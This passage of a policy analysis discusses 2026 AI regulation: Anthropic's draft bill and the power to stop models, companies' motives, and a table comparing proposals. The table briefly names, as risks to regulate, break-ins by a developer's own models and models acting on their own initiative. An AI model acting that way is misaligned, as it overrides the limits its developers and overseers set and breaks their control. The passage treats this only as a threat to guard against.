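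Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to stop a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard of proof should not be so high that the government never uses it. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the reply at length and answers that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterward.

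After the June order against Fable 5, Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a court involved. The bill suggests that the company cared at least as much about limiting the government's power over it as about burdening competitors. The plan Amodei published six weeks later is tougher in several ways. It would have the government license outside testers and, according to Parekh, would mostly let states go beyond federal law.

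### Motives and effects

The companies' best answer to the charge of self-interest is that they have already accepted some burdens themselves. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. OpenAI says it has taken a similar step with its next flagship. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to slow itself down first. But outsiders cannot tell how much these delays set the companies back, and a company may delay a model for several reasons at once.

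Even people inside Anthropic may find it hard to separate commercial motives from safety motives. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better when Anthropic is in the lead, so someone who accepts his theory can sincerely believe that what helps the company also helps safety. His opponents have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls restrict, and its chief executive has opposed Amodei over China and open-source AI.

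A proposal's effects depend on what it requires and whom it covers, not on who suggested it or why. Suppose a leading company persuades a government to require a $1 million test of every model, and two small developers withdraw their products. The public may be safer without one of the models because it could have helped someone attack a hospital, but the other was harmless, and its users have lost a cheap product for no benefit.

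A company's motives matter more when the public cannot check its claims. Only Anthropic and OpenAI know in detail what their unreleased models can do, and both could gain from exaggerating the danger or from hiding it. Embedded evaluators would help, provided the companies do not choose them or control what they publish.

The table compares the proposals by which developers and risks they would reach. None would do much about sexual images made with small open-weight generators; a direct ban like the EU's is a better fit for those.

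| Proposal | Developers it would bind | Risks it reaches best | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter frontier rules (Anderljung and colleagues, Amodei) | The few with the most capable models | Break-ins by a developer's own models; autonomous attacks on well-defended networks | Weak safeguards at other developers; companion chatbots |
| Minimal Standard for frontier models (Timm and colleagues) | Frontier developers with weak safeguards, such as xAI | Misuse of hosted frontier models for weapons or hacking | Models that act on their own initiative; developers behind the frontier |
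| The same standard for every sufficiently capable model | Safeguard laggards at or near dangerous levels of capability | Misuse of hosted models, including attacks on poorly defended systems | Altered open-weight models; developers abroad |
| Company rules (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year, including on their cheap models | Unsafe internal use, theft of secrets and break-ins by models | Companies that catch up cheaply |
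| Incentives and liability (Lyons) | Developers with money and a reputation to lose | Harm to identifiable victims, such as chatbot users or hacked companies | Catastrophes too large to compensate; harm that nobody can trace to a model |
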